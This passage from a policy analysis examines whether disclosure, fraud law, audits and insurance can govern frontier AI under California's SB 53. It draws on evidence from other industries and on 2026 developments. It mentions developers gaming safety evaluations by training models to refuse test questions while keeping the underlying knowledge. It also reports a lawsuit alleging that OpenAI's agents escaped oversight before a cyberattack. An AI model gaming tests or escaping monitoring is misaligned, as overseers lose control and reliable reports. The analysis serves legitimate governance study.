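It is less clear how far pollution itself fell. Factories report their own releases and often estimate rather than measure them. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that some large reported drops did not match the readings. The first digits of the reported figures for lead and nitric acid also didn't follow the usual pattern for genuine data of this kind. Congress also tightened air pollution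 law in 1990, so rules other than disclosure probably caused some of the real reduction.

### Workplace safety

The most convincing evidence comes from workplace safety, where the data come from government inspectors. A 2010 law required mine owners that file reports with the SEC to include their mines' safety records, which were already public on a federal website. Christensen, Floyd, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared mines covered by the law with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC. Safety citations fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent relative to the other mines, but productivity also fell.

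The law had revealed nothing new. Christensen and colleagues thought it probably worked by making people more aware of safety problems, since executives and investors now saw the records alongside the company's profits. If they are right, where a company discloses information and who reads it there can matter as much as the information itself. Safety information may attract less attention from investors in a framework on a developer's website than in a financial report.

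In 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began to issue press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff. Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff had committed similar violations, so *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) measured the effect of publicity by comparing what happened near each group. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers had 73 percent fewer violations. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much. Employers seem to have improved compliance to avoid trouble with their own workers.

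This suggests that an inexpensive rule can have large effects, but the result may not carry over to SB 53. OSHA's inspectors had documented the breaches of official safety standards that it publicized, and SB 53 provides no such standards or inspectors. The nearest equivalent would be an announcement by California's Attorney General that a developer had broken its own safety framework.

### Surgeons' report cards

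In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon, adjusted for how sick the patients were. Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that New York's adjusted death rate had fallen by 41 percent in four years.

In *Is More Information Better?*, however, Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and colleagues (2003) concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. They used Medicare records to compare elderly heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere, including patients who never had surgery. The report cards helped match the sickest patients with suitable hospitals, but doctors and hospitals also shifted surgery towards healthier patients. Sicker patients fared worse, and treatment cost more.

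A surgeon's published death rate can fall while more patients die. Suppose a surgeon has 90 ordinary patients, of whom 2 percent die after surgery, and 10 very sick ones, of whom 20 percent die with surgery and 40 percent without it. If the surgeon operates on all 100, an average of 3.8 die, and the published rate is 3.8 percent. If the surgeon turns away the 10 sickest, the published rate drops to 2 percent, but an average of 5.8 of the 100 patients die. Adjusting the rate for how sick patients are solves this problem only if officials know everything about a patient that the surgeon does.

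An AI developer could improve its published results in a similar way. It could choose tests that its model is likely to pass, or train the model to refuse the test questions without removing the knowledge needed to answer them. The next report would look better, but the model would be just as dangerous in the hands of someone who got around the refusals.

### The general case against mandated disclosure

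The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure usually fails. Their paper *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) survey laws on subjects such as loans, medical consent and privacy. They argue that most people do not want to study complicated decisions and that many lack the background to do so. An explanation that covers everything important is too long to read, and each new form leaves people with less attention for the others. Legislators keep passing these laws because the laws seem cheap and offend few people.

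Examples of failure are easy to find. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, mention that American home loans can involve 50 different disclosure forms, which overwhelm borrowers without stopping predatory lending. Disclosure can also cause harm:

- In several experiments that Guha and colleagues cite, advisers who had disclosed a conflict of interest felt free to give more biased advice. Their clients found it awkward to reject the advice, since that would suggest they distrusted the adviser.
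- When a law made gas stations publish their prices, competition weakened, particularly in poorer areas, because station owners could coordinate more easily.
- After the United States required labels to list sesame as an allergen, more foods listed it, because companies faced less risk from listing sesame needlessly than from leaving it out.

Much of this criticism is about consumers who face a decision they would rather avoid. Supporters of SB 53 mostly have expert readers in mind, many of whom study such documents for a living.

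Ben-Shahar and Schneider's political argument is harder to answer. They argue that legislators who have passed a disclosure law may feel that they have dealt with the problem. Guha and colleagues similarly argue that publishing emissions is a poor substitute for cleaner power or a carbon tax. This should worry analysts who defend disclosure as a way to find out whether government must do more, because the law could make legislators less inclined to consider that question.

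### What the successful rules had in common

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) are more hopeful. In *Full Disclosure*, they studied 18 disclosure policies and described how a successful one works. People notice the information and change what they do, and the company notices their response and improves in the way lawmakers intended. The policy fails if any of these steps fails. It therefore helps if the information reaches people while they are making a decision, as a grade in a restaurant window does. Companies also look for loopholes, so officials have to keep improving the rules.

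Guha and colleagues conclude from the research that readers must be able to understand the information, act on it and verify it, or rely on someone else to do so.

| Rule | What readers saw | Who could act on it | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Accounts in a standard format | Investors, by selling or suing | Outside auditors and the SEC |
| Restaurant grades | One letter | Diners | Public inspectors |
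| Toxic emissions | The amount of each chemical | Investors, neighbors and regulators | Usually nobody |
| Mine safety records | Counts of violations and deaths | Investors and executives | Federal inspectors |
| Workplace press releases | One employer's violations | Workers, and managers of similar workplaces | Federal inspectors |
| Surgeons' report cards | An adjusted death rate | Patients and the doctors who refer them | State health officials |
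| Frontier AI under SB 53 | A policy document and summaries of tests | Officials, employees, investors and large customers | Nobody as a matter of routine |

The two workplace rules meet all three requirements and have the best results. The surgeons' report cards also met them, but failed because a surgeon could improve the figure more easily by turning away patients than by giving better care. So a fourth requirement is that the easiest way to improve the published figure should be to reduce the harm. Emissions reports affected share prices, and probably behavior, even though they were checked very little. The requirements are useful guides, but six cases can't prove that any of them is essential.

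### How frontier AI compares

Injuries in a mine are easy to count, but AI developers have to estimate the risk of catastrophes that haven't happened, so they publish predictions and the results of tests that measure the danger indirectly. Guha and colleagues doubt that developers can reliably predict the effects of their systems. Securities law allows for the same difficulty by protecting companies from liability when their forecasts turn out to be wrong.

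Guha and colleagues prefer that developers report how a system performs and how they tested it, rather than how they built it, because researchers still don't know exactly how design choices affect behavior. For example, Meta trained its Galactica model on carefully selected scientific papers, but it still invented scientific facts. SB 53 partly follows this advice by requiring summaries of risk assessments. But each developer chooses its own tests, so transparency reports are harder to compare than mines' injury records.

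Incidents are the closest thing in AI to injuries that can be counted. Guha and colleagues favor a reporting system like the Food and Drug Administration's public database of harmful drug reactions. California collects incident reports but keeps them confidential. Because its definition of an incident is narrow, the annual totals may stay near zero even in a bad year.

It is unclear how many readers could act on the information. Shen and colleagues point out that customers can't pressure companies that all do the same thing, as when nearly all developers train on as much of the internet as they can. Employees may have more influence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that public assessments can lead developers to improve, particularly when a bad reputation would make recruiting or dealing with regulators harder. This fits Johnson's finding that employers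 worry about their workers' reactions, and leading AI researchers can change jobs far more easily than most factory workers. But this is still a prediction, since no comparable experiment exists for AI.

Frontier AI does worst on independent checking. Shareholders help to police company accounts by suing, but under SB 53 only the Attorney General can sue over missing or false reports. The act also doesn't require outside evaluation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) accepts that a developer could therefore understate the risks of models that only its own staff use. But it argues that the incentive to mislead is weak, because the reports leave a written record that regulators can use if a claim later proves false. That record would discourage lies that someone is likely to discover, but it would help less when a developer honestly reports the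 results of a test that was too easy.

Illinois will be the first American state to require yearly outside audits of large developers, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Comparing developers' reports from before and after the requirement takes effect could eventually show how much auditing adds.

### Food labels and training data

Nutrition labels, which supporters of AI disclosure often cite as a comparison, are a poor model for enforcement. Shen and colleagues report that 48 percent of the products the FDA randomly sampled in 1994 misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture gave up random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. According to Guha and colleagues, Congress's audit office concluded in 1994 that the accuracy of about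 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry.

Competitors sometimes check each other's claims. In 2014 the Supreme Court allowed POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice, to sue Coca-Cola over the label of a juice that contained hardly any pomegranate. A rival AI developer would have the expertise to challenge a doubtful safety claim, and perhaps a commercial reason to do so.

AI inspectors would also have far fewer products to examine. Mondaq reports that analysts expect about 30 models to exceed the state laws' computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But unlike measuring vitamin C, testing a model for dangerous capabilities is not routine laboratory work.

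Shen and colleagues identify three weaknesses in disclosure laws on AI training data. The laws often don't require the information that would serve their stated purpose. Officials seldom check whether companies comply or tell the truth. Even accurate disclosures may not lead companies to change anything.

Shen and colleagues' main example is AB 2013, the California law on training-data summaries that xAI challenged in court. It took effect on the same day as SB 53, so it gives an early look at how the same companies respond to a disclosure law. OpenAI posted a short document saying it used publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google's statement was equally short and covered services from advertising to Gemini, but Google admitted that its data might include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave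 the most detail and tried to address every item in the law. Shen and colleagues judged that none of the three documents was specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

Legislators helped cause this result. An early version of AB 2013 required "a description" of the data, but they weakened this to "a high-level summary" after industry objected. The law also names no agency to enforce it. Shen and colleagues expect the state to rely on its general unfair competition law, which carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A company that fears a copyright lawsuit may rationally risk the penalty rather than describe its data in detail.

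SB 53 is better designed than AB 2013, with more detailed requirements, a named enforcer and much larger penalties. SB 53's filings could still turn out as vague as the AB 2013 summaries, but these differences make the summaries an unreliable guide.

### The first evidence on SB 53

In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, its author, Scott Wiener, thought it was too soon to judge the act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He also thought outside audits might return under California's next governor.

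The incident reports and internal risk summaries that developers send to the state are still not public. In a November report, Ziosi and colleagues advised California to develop its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of them, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so the office has at least one specialist to read the developers' filings.

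Researchers can examine the public documents, but so far they have written more about SB 53 itself than about the quality of what companies filed. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the text of the act with ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague agreement. It concluded that the act provides "disclosure of intent", but that catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated safety and verified compliance.

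*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which examines how developers change their safety frameworks, is the closest thing to a test of the filings. Zhu collected frameworks from 12 developers and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven of them. Zhu counted a change as material if, for example, it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold or how firmly it bound the company, then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn about the change.

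Developers published accounts of eight of the revisions, which together made 392 material changes.

| How the developer's account treated the change | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified it clearly | 140 | 36 percent |
| Mentioned only the general kind of change | 134 | 34 percent |
| Did not mention it | 118 | 30 percent |

Across all 12 revisions, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments, of which 230 weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Developers failed to clearly identify 70 percent of those 230 changes, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

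Google DeepMind, for example, had set one threshold at AI that could substantially accelerate research, such as by doubling the 2020 to 2024 pace. It dropped the doubling and the dates while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access. Its next version kept only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI's published list of 12 changes did not mention the removal.

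SB 53's duty to justify material changes has not obviously made revisions easier to follow. Developers did not clearly identify 60 percent of changes in the three revisions before 2026, and 67 percent in the five since. Zhu draws no conclusion about cause from so few cases. One of the later revisions came from Naver, a South Korean company that SB 53 may not cover, but excluding it hardly changes the result.

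These percentages exclude xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. One revision, completed in June 2026, made 44 changes that count as material under Zhu's definition. Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law, and SB 53 doesn't define a material modification.

The 64 percent figure, which combines changes that developers left out with those they mentioned only vaguely, needs some caution. It falls to 49 percent if one counts changed sections instead of individual commitments. It also excludes five revisions for which Anthropic published a copy with every edit marked, although Anthropic did not do this for its largest revision, in 2026. Zhu coded the changes with help from Anthropic's Claude models, and no other person coded them independently. When other Claude models repeated part of the work, their results often differed on whether an account was clear or vague,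 but seldom on whether it mentioned a change at all. The finding that developers left out 30 percent of changes altogether is therefore more reliable.

Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. The list would cost little to produce, and readers could check it against the two versions. The requirement would need no official safety standard, so a market-oriented analyst who accepts SB 53 should find it easy to accept. It would also help the Attorney General see when a developer has weakened the promises that SB 53 lets the state enforce.

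## Can developers be held to their own published promises as a matter of fraud?

SB 53 lets California penalize a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. Market-oriented analysts can defend this more easily than most regulation, because the developer decides what to promise and the state only enforces those promises. But a developer can write a weak framework, and outsiders may never learn about violations.

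### Why libertarians accept laws against fraud

Even the smallest government that libertarians usually defend punishes fraud. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that the state should only protect people from force, theft and fraud and enforce contracts. Milton Friedman, in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), wanted businesses to pursue profit as long as they competed without deception. The usual reasoning is that a customer who pays because of a lie never agreed to the real deal, so the liar has in effect stolen the money.

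This principle requires little of officials. Suppose a developer promises that outsiders will test every new model for help with bioweapons. A court only has to find out whether outsiders ran the tests, not whether that is the right precaution or how dangerous AI is. The developer has also written the standard, which avoids Ball's objection that SB 1047 enforced safety standards that did not yet exist.

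SB 53 goes further than the principle against fraud. A person killed in an AI-assisted attack may never have paid the developer or read anything it published, in which case the developer took nothing from that person by lying. Fraud laws also mostly don't punish silence, and a developer with no safety policy has no promise to break. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. A strict libertarian could accept holding developers to the policies they publish but reject forcing them to publish one.

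### Where existing law stops

The main federal law against business deception is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A company deceives customers if it says or omits something in a way that is likely to mislead a customer acting reasonably. The point must also be material, meaning likely to affect what customers buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

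An AI company that tells hospitals independent experts have tested its model against hackers, when nobody has, is plainly deceiving them. Deception is less clear if the company promises in its safety framework to keep unreleased models on an isolated network and then doesn't. The hospitals still get the product they paid for, and most of them have never read the framework, which was written for researchers and regulators. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, so it could bring a case, but the company could answer that no purchase depended on that promise. A slogan such as "we take safety seriously" would be safer for the company, because it is too vague for a court to call false.

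Knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material is a crime, and securities law protects investors. But a legislator or researcher who relied on a published safety policy usually has no claim.

The FTC has long enforced companies' privacy policies in this way. It accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2012 Facebook accepted an order to stop. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. Breaking promises to customers can therefore become expensive, but the process is slow because the FTC usually can't fine a company for its first deception.

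### What SB 53 adds

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes two bans on false statements. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The bans apply even if nobody bought anything, so they would cover a lie about the isolated network.

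To address opposition, legislators exempted statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that ran careful tests and wrongly concluded that its model was harmless has not broken the law. If its managers sincerely believed the model was harmless but nobody had tested it, their belief may not have been reasonable. Without such an exemption, lawyers would probably advise developers to say as little as possible about a science that is still changing.

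The exception covers only statements. SB 53 separately requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so a developer that skips a promised test can violate the act even if it never lied about the test.

| Rule | What someone must prove | Does an honest mistake excuse the company? | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-law fraud | A knowing or reckless lie that the victim relied on and lost by | Yes | The victim's losses, and sometimes punitive damages |
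| FTC Act | A material claim that would mislead reasonable customers | No | Usually no fine for a first violation |
| California's unfair competition law | A practice likely to deceive the public | No | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| SB 53's ban on false statements | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the framework | Yes, if it was also reasonable | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
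| SB 53's duty to follow the framework | A departure from the framework | The good-faith exception doesn't apply | Up to $1 million per violation |

### Can a company promise almost nothing?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that a developer could comply with SB 53 by stating that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A developer that has promised more can drop the promise by publishing a new policy.

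Enforcing promises more strictly may even encourage companies to make vaguer ones. If one developer promises to delay any model that scores above 50 percent on a certain weapons test, and another promises to take "appropriate measures", only the first has given a prosecutor something easy to prove.

Negligence law has the opposite effect. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal weight because American courts consider what was reasonable, not only what was customary. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court compared the low price of a receiver with the value of the lost cargo and found a breach of duty. A developer with an empty framework could likewise lose a negligence case if other evidence showed what a reasonable company would have done,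 but only after someone had been harmed.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, shows how a company can withdraw a promise without deceiving anyone. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Version 3.0, effective February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It also promised more disclosure in the new policy, which relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

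Fraud law does not obviously prohibit a company from publicly changing its policy, as Anthropic did, because a broken promise is fraudulent only if the company never meant to keep it. If the law punished every such change, companies would be slower to make promises. But a promise to pause is valuable mainly when pausing is expensive, which is also when a company most wants to withdraw it.

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that all three leading developers, not only Anthropic, have walked back or worked around their safety commitments in the past two years. ARI wants the government to set mandatory standards, so it has a reason to stress these cases, but its claim fits Zhu's finding that most material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them.

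Privacy law offers only a partial solution. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, the company behind Hooked on Phonics, for weakening its privacy policy and applying the new terms to data it had already collected. Those customers had provided their data in return for the old promise, whereas the public gives developers nothing in return for a promise about future AI models.

A legislature could instead require developers to give, say, 90 days' notice before weakening a promise. A developer then couldn't drop a safeguard as soon as it became inconvenient, and officials still wouldn't have to decide which safeguards were best. The drawback is that a developer would also have to wait out the notice period before dropping a rule that had turned out to be mistaken.

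### Is a $1 million penalty enough?

In May 2026 Anthropic said that its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, the top penalty under SB 53, about every 11 minutes. It would take in the $10 million maximum from an earlier draft of the bill in less than two hours.

Developers are probably most tempted to break a promise just before a release. In a June 2026 essay quoted by Willison (2026), Ball wrote that developers recover a significant share of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive.

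Suppose, with invented numbers, that skipping a promised test lets a developer release a model a week early and adds $20 million to its profit. If the developer has a 10 percent chance of paying a $1 million penalty, the expected cost is $100,000. If better detection raises that chance to 80 percent, the expected cost is still only $800,000. Even then, the penalty would have to exceed $25 million to make skipping the test unprofitable.

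The fine alone gives a company of Anthropic's size almost no reason to keep an expensive promise. The state could sometimes count several violations, though, and the developer might lose more from customers and staff leaving after a scandal than from fines. Better detection would make those losses more likely.

### Allegations and enforcement in 2026

In *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, Reuters reported on September 30 that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation. Axios said the investigation was about AI safety. An investigation doesn't mean that any company broke the law, but the FTC can demand internal documents that readers of published policies will never see.

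The Midas Project claims that OpenAI skipped the risk tiers promised in its own framework, which OpenAI disputes. This is the accusation closest to SB 53's central idea, but only the Attorney General could take it to court under the act.

California's November lawsuit against OpenAI also rests partly on claims of broken assurances. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks.

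The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. One possible reason is that the older law lacks the good-faith exception in SB 53's ban on false statements. OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, so it could invoke that exception by arguing that it had honestly and reasonably believed its monitoring worked.

The case also shows how hard it is to check afterwards whether a developer kept a promise. The state's lawyers say OpenAI answered their subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI replies that it published a detailed technical report and commissioned an independent one. To improve its own expertise, California's Department of Justice was planning in November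 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", as Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported.

California obtained another set of promises from OpenAI by negotiation. When Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to a Politico report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A company normally can't change an agreement without the other side's consent, so this kind of promise is harder to withdraw than a policy on a website. But Bonta had unusual leverage because OpenAI needed his approval.

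### What an auditor would check

An independent audit could catch a broken promise before an accident reveals it. An auditor would list the commitments in a developer's framework and ask for evidence, such as test logs, security records and minutes of release decisions, that staff had kept each one. The auditor could then interview employees and repeat some of the tests.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between confirming a developer's assessment and testing its robustness. Outsiders confirm an assessment by examining how the developer carried it out and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. They test its robustness by using different methods of their own to see whether the model is as safe as claimed. Confirmation is enough to find out whether a developer lied about its tests, but only robustness testing is likely to show that honest tests were too easy.

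Either kind of audit requires access to confidential information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance and argues that credible audits depend on this access being deep and secure. Its many coauthors include Ball and Gabriel Weil, who disagree about how much to rely on lawsuits. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. In the Lawfare interview *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed Brundage's case for auditing whole companies instead of individual models. Testing a released model can't show whether employees could have stolen its weights or whether managers ignored a warning.

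Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its model to pass. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI has tried to prevent this in a pilot with Google DeepMind, whose researchers wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

### Who pays the auditor?

Under most current proposals, a developer would choose and pay its own auditor. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. LawAI would rather make developers buy liability insurance, because an insurer could lose its own money if it misjudges a developer.

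Evidence from another industry suggests the objection is serious but better rules can help. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own environmental auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. AI audits would be harder to recheck than chimney readings, but the payment rule should transfer easily.

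Anthropic has proposed something similar. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Anthropic's 2026 policy framework says "self-assessment is not enough" and calls for licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for a lenient evaluator.

The next problem is finding auditors. Panelists at a discussion described in Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* said industry demand was still too weak and investors were hesitant to fund firms in an unproven market. Fathom promotes independent verification, so it has no obvious reason to understate the supply of auditors. ARI therefore wants government to do the checking first and gradually hand it over to private auditors if a healthy market develops. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) expects the federal FRONTIER Act to create such a market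 by requiring audits. A market-oriented analyst has to choose between a larger government testing staff now and a private profession that may take years to grow.

### Illinois and California

Illinois chose to create demand for audits with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 1, 2028, and to publish summaries. That gives auditors almost 18 months to prepare, but leaves developers unaudited for the law's first year. The audits should show whether developers follow their rules, but will do less about rules that are too weak.

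California's AB 1405 addresses the supply of auditors. Its registry may help buyers find a credible auditor, but it doesn't require developers to hire one. If the registry helps meet demand from Illinois, auditors could build a business across both states before Congress acts.

### Ball's case for auditors

Ball's support for audits grew stronger in 2026. In May, he and Ben Buchanan called for mandatory audits under government oversight. The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* attacked the idea as regulatory capture that would benefit Anthropic, which Buchanan advises.

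Ball gave a fuller plan in the June essay *35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do*, shortly before he joined OpenAI. SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* summarizes the essay. Ball argued that Trump's supposedly voluntary testing program had become a licensing system in practice, and that no developer knew what it had to do to get a model approved. He wanted Congress to adopt the states' framework requirements nationally and have private auditors check each developer against its own framework. The auditors would also examine how each developer controls AI systems that help build their successors. The government would certify the auditors, much as it licenses accountants, but would not review models itself.

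Under his 2025 certification plan, private bodies would have written the standards and developers would have earned protection from some lawsuits. Under the new plan, developers write the standards, which makes it closer to a rule against fraud but also revives ARI's objection that a developer can promise very little.

Readers raised the same problem on Ball's website, in a discussion that begins *What if the hardest disagreements around frontier AI are not technical*. One of them noted that Ball had conceded the circularity and expected standards to converge with experience. The reader suggested that, until then, auditors should look for evidence of what a developer had given up for safety, such as a performance gain it had declined. A developer that had only met its own low standard would have no such evidence. The reader admitted that companies could game this evidence too.

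Paul Roetzer, SmarterX's founder, asked who would audit a leading AI company instead of working for one. He guessed that the United States has about 500 top AI researchers. An experienced accountant or security specialist could often confirm that a company ran a promised test, so the shortage of researchers matters more for judging whether the test was any good.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is a voluntary promise to the president that no court can enforce. Illinois, by contrast, will legally require large developers to hire an auditor from 2028.

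Even so, a company could face legal action for advertising that it followed the accord when it did not. The FTC has brought deception cases against companies that falsely claimed to belong to Safe Harbor, a program for transferring personal data from Europe, even though joining was voluntary. To do the same here, the FTC would have to show that the claim mattered to customers and be willing to embarrass the administration that negotiated the accord.

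## Could insurers, courts and investors price AI risk from what is disclosed?

Audits can show whether developers kept their promises, but some market-oriented analysts hope disclosure will also make safety profitable by informing people who have their own money at stake. Insurers would charge careful developers less, courts would make careless ones compensate their victims, and investors would pay more for companies that were less likely to face ruinous claims. Officials would not have to decide which precautions were worth the cost. Tomei and colleagues think this kind of pressure has the advantage of enforcing itself, because it works by directing money. According to PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?*, insurers could end up deciding how much autonomy businesses give their AI agents.

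### How information changes a premium

Imagine that every developer buys a policy that pays $1 billion after a serious accident. Half of the developers are careful and have a 0.4 percent chance of an accident each year, while the other half are careless and have a 1.6 percent chance. An insurer that can't tell them apart expects to pay on 1 percent of its policies each year, so it charges everyone $10 million a year (ignoring its own costs and profit), and a developer that becomes more careful saves nothing on its premium.

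If the insurer can see which developers are careful, it charges them $4 million a year and the careless ones $16 million. Being careful then saves a developer $12 million a year, so any developer that can become careful for less than that has a reason to do so.

Without the information, the market may not survive. Careful developers are paying $10 million for cover that costs the insurer only $4 million, so they may drop the policy and set money aside instead. If they all leave, the insurer has only careless customers and must raise the price to $16 million. This is Akerlof's used-car problem, except that the buyers know more than the seller.

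Insurance premiums have changed behavior in other industries. Tomei and colleagues describe how insurers raised premiums on commercial buildings in areas prone to natural disasters, and owners made improvements such as new roofs to get better rates.

Insurers can ask for test results before quoting a price, and they can usually cancel a policy if the customer lied about something important. An opponent of mandates could argue that insurers therefore don't need a disclosure law. These options may be enough to rank applicants, but an insurer also has to know how often accidents happen, including at companies it doesn't insure. Public incident reports could provide that information. California's reports won't, because they are confidential, and the state's anonymized yearly totals won't show which safety practices the companies involved had followed.

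### What insurers sold in 2026

In 2026 many insurers were preparing to stop covering AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three optional exclusions for generative AI that Verisk introduced in January. Verisk's ISO unit writes the standard wording that most American commercial insurers use. The broadest exclusion removes general liability cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. Another removes only the cover for defamation and similar claims, and the third removes product liability cover for injury and property damage.

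By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. It is less clear how many customers have lost cover. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) describes the same number of exclusions as already in force, but an insurer can file wording without using it. Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions at Verisk, told Jergler that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. *The coverage gap* (aicentral) reports that AIG told a state regulator it had no plans to use its own exclusion yet.

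These exclusions mainly affect ordinary businesses that use AI, but they can also shift risk to developers. A hospital that can't insure itself against a model's mistakes may ask the developer to promise compensation. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in its IPO prospectus that it had given some indemnities with no upper limit.

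Developers have trouble buying enough insurance for themselves. George Lewin-Smith of the AI insurer Testudo said in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* that the largest developers want to buy billions of dollars' worth, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

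| What the figure measures | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's highest limit on a policy for errors by AI models | $50 million | Hindustan Times |
| OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks in 2025 | About $300 million | The Decoder |
| A loss at one company that insurers could absorb, according to the broker Aon | $400 million to $500 million | aicentral |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement, which its insurance did not fully cover | $1.5 billion | Sellers |
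| Potential liabilities of the biggest AI companies, according to specialist insurers | Tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars | Hindustan Times |

The last estimate comes from sellers of AI insurance, who benefit if the danger looks large. But the $1.5 billion settlement was a real cost, five times OpenAI's reported insurance cover.

### What insurers want to know

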